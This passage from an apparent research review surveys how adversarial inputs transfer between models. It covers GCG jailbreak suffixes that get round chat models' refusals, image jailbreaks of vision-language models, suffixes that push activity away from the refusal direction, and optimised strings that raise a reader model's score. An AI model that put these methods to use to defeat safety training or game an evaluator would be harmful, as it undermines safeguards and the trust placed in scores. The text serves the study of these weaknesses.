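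Wang and colleagues warn that an attack that breaks one defence can also break the others in its family. Their evidence is much stronger for purifiers, which clean up an image before passing it to a classifier. Attacks developed against one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight others and the undefended classifier. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which must have helped the attacks transfer. The shared classifier can't be the only reason, though, because attacks developed against a simple blurring filter succeeded less than 10% of the time on three of the strongest purifiers.

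Robust networks are therefore less independent of one another than ordinary ones. If several reader models had similar robustness training, a text that works on all of them might depend on a sensitivity that the training did not remove.

### Why reported transfer rates differ so much

Wang and colleagues also show how much transfer rates depend on the set-up. The table gives average rates for standard PGD and for an attack designed to transfer, on ordinary networks that neither attack used.

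| Attacked network | Limit per pixel | What counts as success | PGD | Attack designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | Any wrong label | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16/255 | The chosen label | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | The chosen label | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Robust Swin-B | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 78.5% | – |

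Attacking a robust network instead of an ordinary one was enough to raise the rate for PGD from 6.2% to 78.5%. This fits the idea that robust networks depend on parts of the image that most networks also use.

Larger changes to an image cause more errors in other networks, partly because they damage the picture. When Liu and colleagues made attacks with a typical change of 1 or 2 steps out of 255 per pixel, other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. With a typical change of about 23 steps, accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. But random noise of that size also lowered accuracy, to between 67% and 86%, so not every error counted as transfer came from a shared weakness.

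Transfer also depends on the task. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD attacks produced the chosen label in a new network more than half the time, compared with 0.0% of the time in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Nakkiran used small images with only ten classes, and both of his networks had the same design.

Researchers also calculate transfer rates differently. Some divide by all altered images, and others only by those that fooled the network under attack. When Waseda and colleagues tested attacking two networks together, the rate of same mistakes roughly doubled as a share of all 5,000 images, from 8.5% to 16.8%, but roughly tripled as a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, from 9.3% to 28.0%.

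### Is interference a feature or a bug?

Interference is a bug in the artificial task, because the evidence fully determines the correct class and a network with enough dimensions made no such errors. Adding a little ship to a picture of a frog provides no evidence that the picture shows a horse. Yet 98% of attacks transferred when the data fixed the arrangement of the classes. This is best described as a bug that networks share because they were trained on the same data, so testing on a held-out network trained on that data would not reveal it.

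The distinction between interference and real evidence is less clear in the altered images. If the class directions have length one, the formula for the best attack changes the evidence for the target class in proportion to $1 - w_t^\top w_s$, which is always positive. An attack towards "horse" therefore adds some real evidence of a horse as well as interference, and a new network trained on the relabelled images might learn from that evidence. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the relabelling experiments in a similar way. If so, those experiments don't rule out interference as the reason the attacks worked on the first network.

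Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether it interferes with the directions that decide the class. This supports Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features, because brittleness then can't always be determined from the data alone.

Giving a network more room to represent features, without changing the data, could separate the explanations. Weaknesses caused by interference should shrink, while those caused by brittle patterns in the data should remain. This worked in the artificial task, but nobody can say how much of the transfer between full-sized networks comes from each source without a way to control superposition in them.

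Language models also compress heavily. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers. If models trained on similar text arrange their features similarly, a meaningless string could raise several models' scores without containing any information about the task.

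## Optimised text suffixes and how far they carry between language models

AI companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that a short run of apparently random tokens at the end of a request can make a model answer it anyway. A prompt that gets round a refusal is called a jailbreak. One suffix can work on many unrelated requests, so it can hardly contain information about each of them, and its effect is almost entirely reader exploitation. If the suffix also works on models that weren't used to find it, those models probably share a weakness with the ones that were.

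### What the search looks for

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the tokens of an agreeing opening, the search minimises

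$$-\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss covers only the start of the model's answer, because Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun to agree would usually continue. They summed the loss over many requests and several models so that the search would favour suffixes that worked across them.

An image attack can change every pixel by a tiny amount, but a text attack has to swap whole tokens. The search uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to try. There is also no limit on how much the prompt can change, and anyone who reads it can see the suffix.

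Some strings from an earlier search made sense to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reports that "because" appeared in triggers for "why" questions, though the triggers for the language model GPT-2 were nonsense. "Because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, so that trigger probably exploited a real but brittle pattern in the data. The triggers transferred between models, but the models were all trained on the same dataset.

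### The first figures and the attempt to repeat them

Zou and colleagues ran their search on Vicuna, an open chat model, and a few similar models. On Vicuna, they obtained harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but the results still show how much transfer can vary between models. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

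Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same kinds of models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They subtracted the share of harmful answers without the suffix from the share with it, just as the gain compares a reader's score with and without an artifact. The average difference was zero for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all trained by preference optimisation, which rewards a model for the kind of answer people prefer. The suffixes transferred to some, but not all, of the models without this training.

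Searching directly on the preference-optimised models didn't produce suffixes that transferred either. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. These failures are only weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were made for. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three suffixes made for both Llama models together had no effect on either.

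The two sets of results are compatible. Zou and colleagues' headline figures show what the best attacks achieved. Meade and colleagues claim that most runs of the search fail to find a good suffix, and that suffixes from one source don't work on most other models. They don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, and they too found transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4.

Suffixes transferred much more readily to new requests than to new models. On models trained to refuse using only example answers, suffixes optimised on 25 requests also worked on requests about different subjects, such as hate speech. Refusal is the same response to every harmful request, so a single trigger can undo it each time. A gain on new questions therefore doesn't always mean that the added text contains information.

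### Pictures that did not transfer

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and answers in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 such models and optimised pictures to make them answer harmful requests. The pictures always worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision or language component.

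Attacks on image classifiers had transferred better when they targeted several classifiers at once, so Schaeffer and colleagues optimised pictures against eight vision-language models together. The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one. Each picture worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

The researchers found transfer only between models that were almost copies of each other. They took four existing models with identical components and starting weights, three of which had been trained on extra data. A picture made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. After a model had gone through its data three times instead of once, a picture made for the earlier version raised its score only from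 about 30% to 40%. Pictures did not transfer at all to a model that had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages instead of one.

Attacking eight near-copies of a target together finally brought the target's score close to the maximum, except when the target was the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues, too, say they have not ruled out transferable images.

### Shared inputs and private coordinates

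*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation for why text attacks transfer and these pictures didn't. Suppose again that two networks are rotated copies of each other, so any change to the input affects both equally. The first network turns an input $x$ into $H$ internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and produces the output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second network has internal numbers $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top w$.

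Now add a change $\delta$ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The most damaging $\delta$ for the first network points along $w$, and its relative effect on the second is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2},$$

the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. For a random rotation, this is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 internal numbers, the second network feels only about 1% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

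The proof assumes that its two networks agree on every possible input, which guarantees that input attacks transfer between them. Real models agree on most ordinary text, and the transfer experiments are meant to test whether they also agree on strange strings. The half of the proof about internal attacks is more useful, and the researchers tested it on language models.

One study used soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that go straight into a model in place of the numbers for ordinary tokens. Soft prompts made for one model had almost no effect on independently developed models of the same width. But they transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. When any two of these versions processed the same text, their internal states had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

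On this account, a picture behaves like an internal attack because each vision-language model has its own connecting layer, which translates pictures into the language model's coordinates. Two results support this. Text suffixes transferred between vision-language models of the same kind, although one suffix could work 100% of the time on some models and never on others. Attacks also transferred when the researchers skipped the connecting layer and optimised the translated picture directly. But calling a picture an internal attack stretches the term, since changes to pixels transfer well between image classifiers. Transfer seems to depend on whether two models process the input in compatible ways before it has its effect.

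A soft prompt could contain a lot of information about a task and still be useless to every other model, because no other model has the same embedding space. Low transfer is therefore very weak evidence that a soft prompt lacks such information. It is stronger evidence for a text prompt, since the models at least share a language.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Most studies of transfer use a handful of suffixes. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small models. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

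They also exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak, and its suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, where they very rarely succeeded. This may be because a suffix strong enough to jailbreak a well-guarded model also works on a weaker one. But Qwen was also the model on which its own suffixes worked most widely, so it may simply be vulnerable to many strings.

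To see what happens inside the models, Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that other researchers had linked to refusing. It is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding $v$ to a model's activity can make it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The "push" of a suffix is how far it moves the activity away from this direction:

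$$\text{push} = a^{\text{request}} \cdot v \;-\; a^{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot v.$$

The researchers also measured how strongly each request activated the refusal direction before adding a suffix, and how far the suffix moved the activity in all other directions. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each quantity rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

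| Suffixes made on | Tested on | Request's alignment with refusal | Push away from refusal | Shift in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* |

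For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. Transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded too rarely to draw any conclusions. The shift in other directions helped in some models and hurt in others, so its role is unclear.

The link with push is a limited explanation, because a model that is about to comply will naturally show less of the activity that goes with refusing, and push can only be measured once the model has read the suffix. Ball and colleagues also intervened by rewording requests so that they activated the refusal direction more or less strongly. The changes in alignment correlated with the changes in success at only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both correlations have the expected sign, but they account for only about 1% and 3% of the variation.

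Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. This fits the idea that the suffixes act on the decision to refuse, largely regardless of the request's subject. Many developers train their models to refuse the same sorts of requests, so a suffix could transfer between models by disrupting this shared behaviour, even if it contains no pattern that is predictive in ordinary text.

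### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from every model. Many of these prompts used tricks a person could follow, such as role-play or a request in another language, so the results concern jailbreaks in general and not just suffixes.

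To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model represented as close neighbours. They rated models as more similar when more of these neighbours matched. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

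This correlation could have other causes. For example, an encoded request works only on a model that can decode it, so two models might share jailbreaks because both are capable. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model on another model's answers to harmless requests and on examples of the student's own refusals. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, although the student had never seen that model respond to a harmful request.

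The imitated model didn't change during this experiment, so the student's weaknesses must have become a better guide to that model's. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit shared representations and are not quirks of individual models. The evidence for this is good, but similarity can't fully explain transfer. Their similarity measure is the same in both directions, and they averaged transfer over both, so their analysis can't account for the asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

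### What can distort a transfer rate

Weakly defended target models can make suffixes seem to transfer better than they do. Without any suffix, Koala 7B gave harmful answers to 20% of Meade and colleagues' test requests and Vicuna 7B to 12%, compared with none for Llama 2 7B. Subtracting this baseline removes the successes that didn't depend on the suffix, but it doesn't measure how easily unusual input makes a model comply. Meade and colleagues trained one model to imitate Llama 2's answers, and it then refused almost every harmful request. But within a few steps, the search found suffixes that made it comply, because its training hadn't taught it to resist them. A random string of the same length as the suffix would be a useful control.

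Transfer rates can also be compared with the success rates of direct attacks on the same target. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that GCG suffixes optimised against each undefended model worked 71% of the time on Vicuna 13B, 28% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% on Llama 3 8B. A 7% transfer rate would therefore match a direct attack on Llama 3 but fall far short of one on Vicuna.

Trying many suffixes and reporting the best can also make a weak effect look impressive. In one of Ball and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2, only 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs (1.4%) succeeded. Trying 100 such suffixes on every request, and counting the request as broken if any of them worked, would give a success rate of about 75% if the outcomes were independent. In practice, successes cluster on certain requests, so the rate would be lower, but still far above 1.4%.

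Sampling several answers has the same effect. Angell and colleagues score a jailbreak by the best of ten answers from the target model, so a prompt that works one time in ten would count as a success about 65% of the time. This measures danger sensibly, since an attacker can keep trying, but it is a poor measure of how similarly two models usually respond. In one comparison, Meade and colleagues also report the best of 21 sources for each target. This makes transfer to weakly guarded models look stronger, but it also makes the near-zero results for Llama 2 and Starling more convincing.

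Scoring is another weak point. Zou and colleagues checked answers for certain phrases, which is easy but can count a useless answer as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the usual scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. They attribute this to jailbreaks tending to make a model less capable as well as more compliant, so that it may stop refusing but write nothing useful.

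In an extreme example, Du and colleagues trained models to respond to certain suffixes with harmless text that didn't sound like a refusal. For one type of attack, between 96% and 100% of the answers that looked like successes were harmless. Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods built on the same judge model and found large differences in how well they matched human labels. Methods that used a single overall verdict generally did worse than those that broke the judgement into parts. Ball and colleagues checked their judge against a person on 2,000 answers, and the two agreed on 98.65%, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain their results.

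Common ancestry is harder to correct for. The student models and the fine-tuned versions of Llama both show that related models can share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues got their highest success rates on models whose answers Vicuna had learned from, so success on GPT-3.5 was a less independent test than it appeared. Companies often don't disclose which other models' answers they trained on, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a held-out reader is unrelated. The two-stage vision-language model shows that being related doesn't guarantee transfer.

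### What high and low rates justify

Researchers could reasonably conclude that several unrelated, well-guarded models share a weakness if the same suffix makes them give harmful answers far more often than a random string does. This assumes that the researchers fixed the suffix before testing it on any new models and scored the answers strictly. The result would not show that the suffix means anything, because it may only make the models more ready to stop refusing. A meaningless string that raises a summary's score could pass the same test, though this would be harder than for a jailbreak, which only has to reverse one decision.

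A low transfer rate is informative only if the suffix works well on its source and a direct attack can break the target. If both hold, the suffix probably relies on something in the source that the target lacks. If the suffix works poorly on its source, the search has failed and we learn almost nothing about the target from the rate. If even direct attacks fail, the target's defences may hide any weakness it shares with the source. A low rate for the suffixes from one search doesn't rule out others that would transfer, which is why Meade and colleagues ask researchers to report how many times they ran the search.

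## Patches and unreadable text made to help a model

The search methods that find jailbreak suffixes can also find inputs that help a model do its task well. This is closer than jailbreaking to the situation of a writer whose reward depends on a reader's score. The resulting inputs can look as strange as attacks.

### Stickers that make objects easier to recognise

People who install a vision system often control the objects it has to recognise. A drone operator, for example, can repaint the landing pad. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used this freedom to turn the usual attack around. Instead of raising a network's loss, they searched for the change that lowers it most:

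$$\delta_{unadv} = \underset{\delta \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\; L(\theta; x + \delta, y),$$

where $\Delta$ is again the set of permitted changes. In their main experiments the change is a patch, a small square of pixels that works like a sticker, and each class has its own. To make the tiger patch, the search pastes it onto training photographs of tigers at random positions, sizes and angles. After each step it adjusts the patch's pixels so that a network with fixed weights gives "tiger" a higher probability.

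Patches covering about 5% of the picture raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3%. On photographs with simulated blur, snow and other damage, they raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the search for the patches had used no damaged photographs. The researchers also taped printed patches to four real objects and photographed each object from 18 camera positions, with and without its patch. The table shows how often a standard classifier recognised the objects.

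| Object | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

The classifier recognised the car in 15 photographs instead of 4. The improvement for the coffee pot comes from only three photographs.

### Encoding an answer and conveying information

These patches work partly because whoever places them already knows the correct label. The researchers put the tiger patch on tigers and the minibus patch on minibuses, so a network could classify every photograph correctly from the patch alone. Salman and colleagues remark that someone who controlled every pixel could presumably just encode the correct label in the image.

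An artifact encodes an answer if its writer knows the answer and adds a mark that stands for it. An artifact conveys information if it describes something about the case that would also help with other questions, including ones the writer hasn't seen. A tiger patch can't help anyone tell whether the tiger is asleep. In the school example, a writer that had seen the results of a pupil's next test could list them, and the reader would predict them perfectly. A note that "this pupil forgets to carry when adding" would lead to worse predictions on that test, but it would also help with the one after it.

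A text can encode an answer and still be readable. A sign with the word "tiger" on it does so, and so did Cetin and colleagues' teacher when it copied the solution into its explanation. Measuring the statistical link between artifact and answer doesn't help either. If there are ten equally common classes and each has its own patch, the patch carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the label, which is all there is to know. A QR code for the class carries exactly as much, but an image classifier has no way to decode it. (Salman and colleagues tried QR codes with separate decoding software, which coped less well with damaged pictures than the classifier did with their patches.)

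Encoding the answer in a landing pad's markings is harmless, because the owner already knows that the object is a landing pad. It matters when a reward is supposed to measure how well a writer has understood something, because the writer may only be passing on an answer it was given.

In one experiment, Salman and colleagues optimised the texture of a landing pad to help a network on a simulated drone estimate the pad's position relative to the drone more accurately. The drone then landed faster and more reliably. The texture was the same wherever the drone was, so it could not have encoded the relative position. It must have made the position easier for the network to work out, much as bright paint might for a person. It could still have relied on peculiarities of that network, the only one they tried it on.

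### Patches on other networks

Salman and colleagues made textures for simulated vehicles using a ResNet-50 and tested them on a ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family. The textures still improved recognition, though the researchers did not set out to test whether a patch made for one network helps another.

In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test with four architectures and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They used Salman and colleagues' method to make patches that frame the picture. The table shows accuracy on otherwise unaltered photographs.

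| Patches made for | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 92.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 99.6% | 81.1% | 66.3% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 99.2% | 77.4% | 67.9% |
| ShuffleNet | 56.1% | 87.8% | 99.6% | 69.5% |
| MobileNet | 68.6% | 84.5% | 71.8% | 99.9% |

Every set of patches helped its own network and harmed the other three, by about 21 points on average. A plain frame would have been a useful control, because the patches covered a fifth of a very small picture, and losing that area might confuse a network whatever the frame contained. The patterns themselves may have been useless to the other networks, or even slightly helpful, rather than misleading. But any help they gave was too small to make up for the lost area, even though each patch identifies the class perfectly.

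Using the same method on all four networks at once produced patches that made three of them do worse than with no patch. Wang and colleagues got all four above 98% with their own method, which starts from a pattern that another network recognises as the class without any photograph. They report that adding networks to the search also improved results on networks outside it.

### Sentences that models can translate back

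A text that encodes one answer is of little use for other questions, so a good way to test for information is to ask questions that played no part in the search. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, did this with text that people can hardly read. For an ordinary passage $S$, they looked for a string $x$ from which language models could recover the passage. The search tries to make this score as high as possible:

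$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{m,\,t} \log p_m(S \mid t, x).$$

$p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the original passage, and $t$ is an instruction, such as to translate the string into natural language. The sum covers every model and instruction used in the search. The search begins with the words of $S$ in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then swaps one token at a time, guided by gradients as in GCG, and keeps the candidate that makes the original passage most probable. The researchers used two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A short passage about starfish became a jumble of punctuation, code fragments and stray words.

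They then gave the strings to various models, along with questions in ordinary English. One set of passages stated invented facts about fictional companies and people, so the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. The baseline was the search's starting point, the shuffled words with added symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers.

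| Readers | Questions | Original text | Shuffled words | Unreadable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two models used in the search | Invented facts | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Five other models | Invented facts | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| The two models used in the search | Arithmetic | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Five other models | Arithmetic | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The score of 0.80 is good evidence that the strings convey information. The search rewarded only recovery of the passage, so it had no answers to encode, and GPT-4o could hardly have named the right product of an imaginary company from a trigger with no content. On arithmetic, the five held-out models did better than the two used in the search. The held-out models are mostly stronger, so a model's ability seems to have mattered more on this task than whether it was used in the search.

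The scores behind the held-out average also vary widely. On invented facts, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.63 and 0.65, while the three larger models scored between 0.88 and 0.93. GPT-3.5 is again a less independent test than the others because it is linked to Vicuna and generated the invented facts.

### Are the unreadable strings "features"?

The title borrows its claim from Ilyas and colleagues, but the strings differ from altered photographs in that they keep many of the original words. The unreadable version of a sentence about a share price rising by 20% still contains "stock", "price", "last", "week", "20%" and the name of the company, though not "increased". Duan and colleagues found that tokens from the original text generally had the most effect on a model's internal state, and they conclude that models filter out the noise and infer how the remaining words fit together. When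 they ran the search without the original words, performance was "significantly sub-optimal".

The surviving words can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled version contains all of them and scored only 0.54 on invented facts. The search must have added something, and some of it is ordinary meaning in an odd form. In a string about a company's new packaging, the search inserted "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which resembles a German word for packaging material, so a person who knows both languages could read part of the string. The search may also have restored hints about which words belong together.

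Another comparison overstates how well the strings work. When the researchers deleted the least influential 30% of tokens from the arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B solved 24% of them, compared with 75% of the unreadable versions. But in the example they print, the deletion removed a number needed for the answer, so no reader could have solved that problem. The held-out models' advantage over shuffled words on arithmetic also shrank from 27 points to 18 when the passage came in one message and the question in the next.

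In the relabelling experiments with photographs, the visible object contradicted the label, so a network that learned the label had to use something else. In the garbled text, the visible words agree with the hidden meaning. A closer match to the photograph experiments would be a string that is built from the words of one sentence but that models translate as another. If held-out models answered according to the hidden sentence, that would be strong evidence that models use features people can't read. The existing results support only the weaker claim that language models can recover meaning from text too garbled for most people to read.

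### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They replaced the instructions with unreadable versions and left the answers alone. As controls, they trained other models on random tokens or on nothing at all in place of the instructions. These are the overall scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks:

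| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unreadable | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

In direct comparisons of their answers, models trained on the unreadable instructions also won about half the time against those trained on ordinary ones.

In some cases the instructions contributed little. Gemma's score fell by only 0.023 without instructions, and on multiple-choice questions Llama 3 8B did slightly better with random or empty instructions than with ordinary ones. The evidence that models learned anything from the unreadable instructions comes mainly from Llama 3 70B, which scored 0.117 higher with them than with empty ones. There was no control with shuffled words, so the original words that survived in the instructions might account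 for most of this gain.

In a separate test, models trained on unreadable arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, while models trained on the ordinary versions solved 20.6%. Reader models can evidently get better at reading a strange style, so a writer's score will rise if the reader trains on its texts.

### Prompts that one model learns to write for another

A prompt that stays the same for every question can help only by explaining the task or by correcting a consistent bias in the reader model, because it can't encode the answer to any individual question.

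Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, trained a writer of such prompts by reinforcement learning, with the success of a frozen language model as the reward. In one task the frozen model read a sentence followed by the prompt, and then filled in a blank with "great" or "terrible". The researchers worried that a reward based simply on the probability of the right word would favour prompts that push every sentence towards one class. They therefore used the gap between the correct class $c$ and its closest rival,

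$$\mathrm{Gap}_z(c) = P_z(c) - \max_{c' \ne c} P_z(c'),$$

where $P_z(c)$ is the probability of class $c$ with prompt $z$, and multiplied it by a large number whenever the answer was right.

Five-token prompts raised accuracy on this task to 92.5%, from 82.8% with a handwritten prompt. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for rewriting sentences in a different mood. When Deng and colleagues restricted the writer to fluent text, the score for keeping the meaning of the sentence fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Handwritten prompts scored 64.2, so the restricted search had missed better fluent prompts, and its low score doesn't show that good prompts have to be gibberish.

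The gibberish prompts transferred surprisingly well to other models. Two-token prompts learned on a medium-sized GPT-2 gave the largest RoBERTa model an accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 90.7% for prompts learned on that RoBERTa model itself, although GPT-2 and RoBERTa have different training objectives. However, prompts learned on the smallest RoBERTa gave the GPT-2 models accuracies of 59% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models share structures that such prompts activate. The results fit that conclusion but don't show whether the prompts identify the task or correct a bias that all these models have.

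They also found that prompts moved more easily from small models to large ones than from large models to small ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a study of suffixes that make a model answer in German, found the opposite. A suffix made for Gemma 2 2B worked 65% of the time on an older model of the same size, but 5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

### How much of the gain survives a change of model

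More recent methods usually have a language model write the prompt in ordinary sentences and revise it based on the reader model's mistakes. These prompts are easier to read than those of *RLPrompt*, but the gains still shrink or disappear on other models. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually also improved results on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and sometimes performed worse than the starting prompt. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts made for GPT-3.5 gave gains of 1.3% to 3.3% on GPT-4o. In *APO-DD* (2026), on separating overlapping conversations, two kinds of optimised prompt improved results on Qwen3.5-9B. On Gemma-4-12B, one kind was never worse than the starting prompt, while the other was worse in most settings.

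In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt separately for each of 11 models, on questions about whether one statement follows from another, and then swapped the prompts. Using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. When one model's prompt worked well on a second model, the second model's prompt didn't necessarily work well on the first.

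Chlenski and colleagues also measured how a new prompt shifted each model's confidence on individual questions. Across pairs of models, the shift in one explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions agreed closely, shifted in largely unrelated ways. This suggests that the same instructions act differently on different models. The 9% figure is probably too low, though, because the commercial models often didn't report a probability for every answer, and the researchers had to fill the gaps with a fixed low value.

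### Good advice that suits one model

The most detailed comparison uses chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for eight models. They then took the best prompt for each of seven models and tested it on the other seven. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

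Optimisation helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most, raising its accuracy from 26.3% by up to 7.57 points, but the resulting prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. The only prompt that helped every other model came from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, whose own accuracy had risen by about two points. It improved the others by between 0.18 and 3.10 points, and took DeepSeek V4 Pro above the best average that any method had reached by optimising on DeepSeek directly. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing its answer, so its gain can't have come from better formatting, which may be one reason its prompt helped other models.

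Flash Lite's prompts were readable and relevant to chess. On average, about 78% of their text was worked examples and the rest was advice on chess. Examples suit some models better than others. A method that adds only examples, chosen from puzzles the model had already solved, raised Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 32.4% but, when applied separately to GPT-5.6 Luna, lowered that model's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. So the prompt's failure on other models is weak evidence that it exploited Flash Lite. It more likely contained real information in a form that Flash Lite could use and several other models could not.

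A prompt that works across models does not necessarily improve the wider skill. Lesort and colleagues had three models play against a chess engine with prompts that had improved their puzzle-solving, but the average quality of the models' moves did not improve significantly.

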